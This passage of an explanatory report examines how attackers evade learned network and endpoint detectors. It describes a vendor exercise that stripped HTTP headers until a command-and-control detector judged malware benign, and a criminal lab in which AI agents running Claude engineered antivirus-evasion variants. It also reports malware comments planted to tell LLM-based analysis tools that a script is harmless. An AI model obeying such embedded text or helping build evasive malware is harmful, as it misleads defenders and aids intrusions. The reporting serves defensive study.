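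It may take less work to start from known break-ins. When an organisation discovers an intrusion by other means, such as stolen data turning up, it can find the intruder's flows in its stored records and check what score the detector gave them. This would show how often detectors miss real intruders, though it would still be hard to tell whether the intruder had shaped the traffic on purpose.

### An attack on a command-and-control detector

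MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. One case concerns a deep-learning detector for command-and-control traffic, and was an exercise by the vendor's own researchers rather than an attack. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, a copy of the entry, identifies them as the AI research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls.

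The team collected about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious packet headers from HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. They trained a stand-in for the company's production model, which caught about 99% of malicious headers with a false positive rate of about 0.01%. It classified a header from known malware as malicious with more than 99% confidence. The team then removed header fields that command-and-control traffic does not usually need, such as caching instructions, and adjusted the headers after each query. The model eventually classified them as benign with more than 80% confidence.

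The entry does not make clear whether the shipped product failed. Its summary describes a model built to resemble the production one, but the final step mentions an online evasion of the spyware detection model. An outsider would also struggle to collect 60 million labelled headers. The change was simple, though, and someone who writes both the malware and the server could try it without a surrogate model. This supports the view that an attacker can accomplish a lot with knowledge of the protocol alone.

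PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion* describes another exercise by the same team, which got past a detector of machine-generated domain names by altering the names with a generic method. Infected machines often try long lists of such names to find their controller. AVID (2023), another public register, also lists the command-and-control case, with Palo Alto Networks' malware detection system as the affected product. Anyone who counts incidents by adding up the registers' entries would count one exercise several times and might mistake it for a crime.

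### Attackers who test security products

Real attackers test their tools against commercial detectors, at least on individual computers. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* described a criminal operation that used AI agents to develop malware and test it against endpoint detectors, which monitor programs on one machine rather than network traffic. A generator with nearly 80 modules produced variants of malicious programs to test more than 70 evasion techniques. According to *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds*, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 set the rules, while others handled testing, stealth and documentation. The group recorded rising success rates, but investigators found that the evidence did not support them. Aviatrix's summary of what appears to be the same case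 lists products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft among the targets.

The group tested in private, so it did not need to probe a victim. To do the same against a network detector, it would also have needed a realistic copy of the target's network, which AI agents do not supply. The agents may still weaken the cost argument, since Berlin said the expensive part was building a tool that produces varied attacks. Sophos discovered the operation because a strange computer in a customer's network set off alerts. Criminals who test on machines that send no alerts to anyone would not be discovered this way.

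Counts of AI-assisted attacks depend on what each study includes. Sophos analysts reviewed 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that staff had tagged as involving AI for *Fake AI, real malware*, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. They added four cases from other investigations, including one in which an attacker used the coding assistant Cursor to evade detection. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, began a similar study with 405 malware samples, some of which merely had "ChatGPT" in their file names.

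*Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, from Cisco's research group Talos (Fetterman, 2026), describes malware containing text meant to mislead a language model, which is a more direct sign that attackers expect automated defences. Many analysis tools now extract the readable text from a suspicious file and send it to a language model along with the analyst's question. If the model treats a sentence in the file as an instruction, the malware's author can influence the answer.

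The earliest example, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a comment at the top telling AI systems that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers, though it has no code for that. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers. Talos collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques shifted the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

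A technique that works 35% of the time can be worthwhile when it takes two lines of text and the comment has no effect on the program. But Fetterman notes that the message must be readable, so defenders can search for it. That is also why Talos could count these samples, whereas an attacker who changes packet timing leaves nothing as easy to find. The number of samples does not show how common the practice is, because Talos looked specifically for such text.

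A classifier that receives only packet counts and sizes cannot read these messages, but a language model that summarises network alerts might if the alerts contain text the attacker chose, such as a web address. The Talos samples also show attackers adapting to a defence they only suspect is there, without seeing any verdicts.

### What vendors claim

Companies that sell or run learned detectors mostly describe what the detectors can do. Unit 42 writes that deep learning in an intrusion prevention system can find unseen variants of command-and-control traffic, including modified and incomplete packets, where fixed patterns fail. Another Unit 42 post describes a detector for traffic from PowerShell Empire, a tool for controlling computers after a break-in. The researchers trained it on real traffic and AI-generated data, and say that it "will effectively counter" evasion attempts.

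That last claim is a prediction about attackers. Tests on generated variants can show that a detector resists those variants, but in the hardening experiments described earlier, resistance to familiar changes was a poor predictor of resistance to an attacker who keeps adapting. Testing the prediction would require attackers who can respond to the new detector, or detection rates on live traffic before and after its introduction. Cloudflare's claims about AI Labyrinth, its decoy pages for crawlers, also lack such evidence.

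Operators also differ in how much they let a model decide alone. The phishing detector in Apruzzese and colleagues' study blocked or allowed pages automatically and sent only the uncertain ones, a few per cent at most, to people for review. Facebook combines its models' verdicts with other signals before choosing a response. Cloudflare's bot management scores each web request, and customers write the rules that act on the score. A customer can let the model decide by blocking every low score, or can only log the scores. The harm from false alarms therefore depends on these rules.

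### An outage without an attacker

On 18 November 2025, a fault involving Cloudflare's bot classifier caused its network to fail for several hours. Cloudflare (2025) ruled out an attack and traced the failure to a change in database permissions. After the change, a query returned duplicate entries for a "feature file", which tells the classifier which features to use. The file doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to every machine in the network. It exceeded a size limit in the software on those machines, which crashed, according to the company's explanation quoted by Willison (2025).

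The failures began at 11:20 UTC. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on external monitoring, found that requests failed when the bot management system tried to evaluate them. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected thousands of websites and services, including X. Services had largely recovered by 14:30 and fully recovered by 17:06.

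According to Stas in Ops (2025), Cloudflare was running two versions of its software. The newer one crashed and returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0. Low scores indicate bots, so a customer whose rules blocked low scores would have turned away real people too, with no error message to reveal the cause. Scarfone and Mell's advice to buy sensors that let some traffic through when overloaded would have helped with the crash, but not with a detector that keeps running and gives wrong scores.

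Frequent updates, such as the retraining cycles of Ioannou and colleagues, increase this risk. A model could pass their acceptance test and then fail to load in the production software. Sending each update to a few machines first would catch such a fault, but the rest would stay on the old version for longer.

The outage also shows how hard it is to tell a fault from an attack. Cloudflare's staff first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, chief executive Matthew Prince admitted in a passage quoted in Aggregoctt's *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. They restored service by stopping the spread of the new file and installing an older one.

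Customers who bypassed Cloudflare to get back online would have lost its filtering. Krebs (2025) lists questions that companies should ask afterwards, such as who approved emergency changes to DNS or routing, and whether anyone plans to undo them. A site whose server address became public during the bypass may remain open to direct attack.
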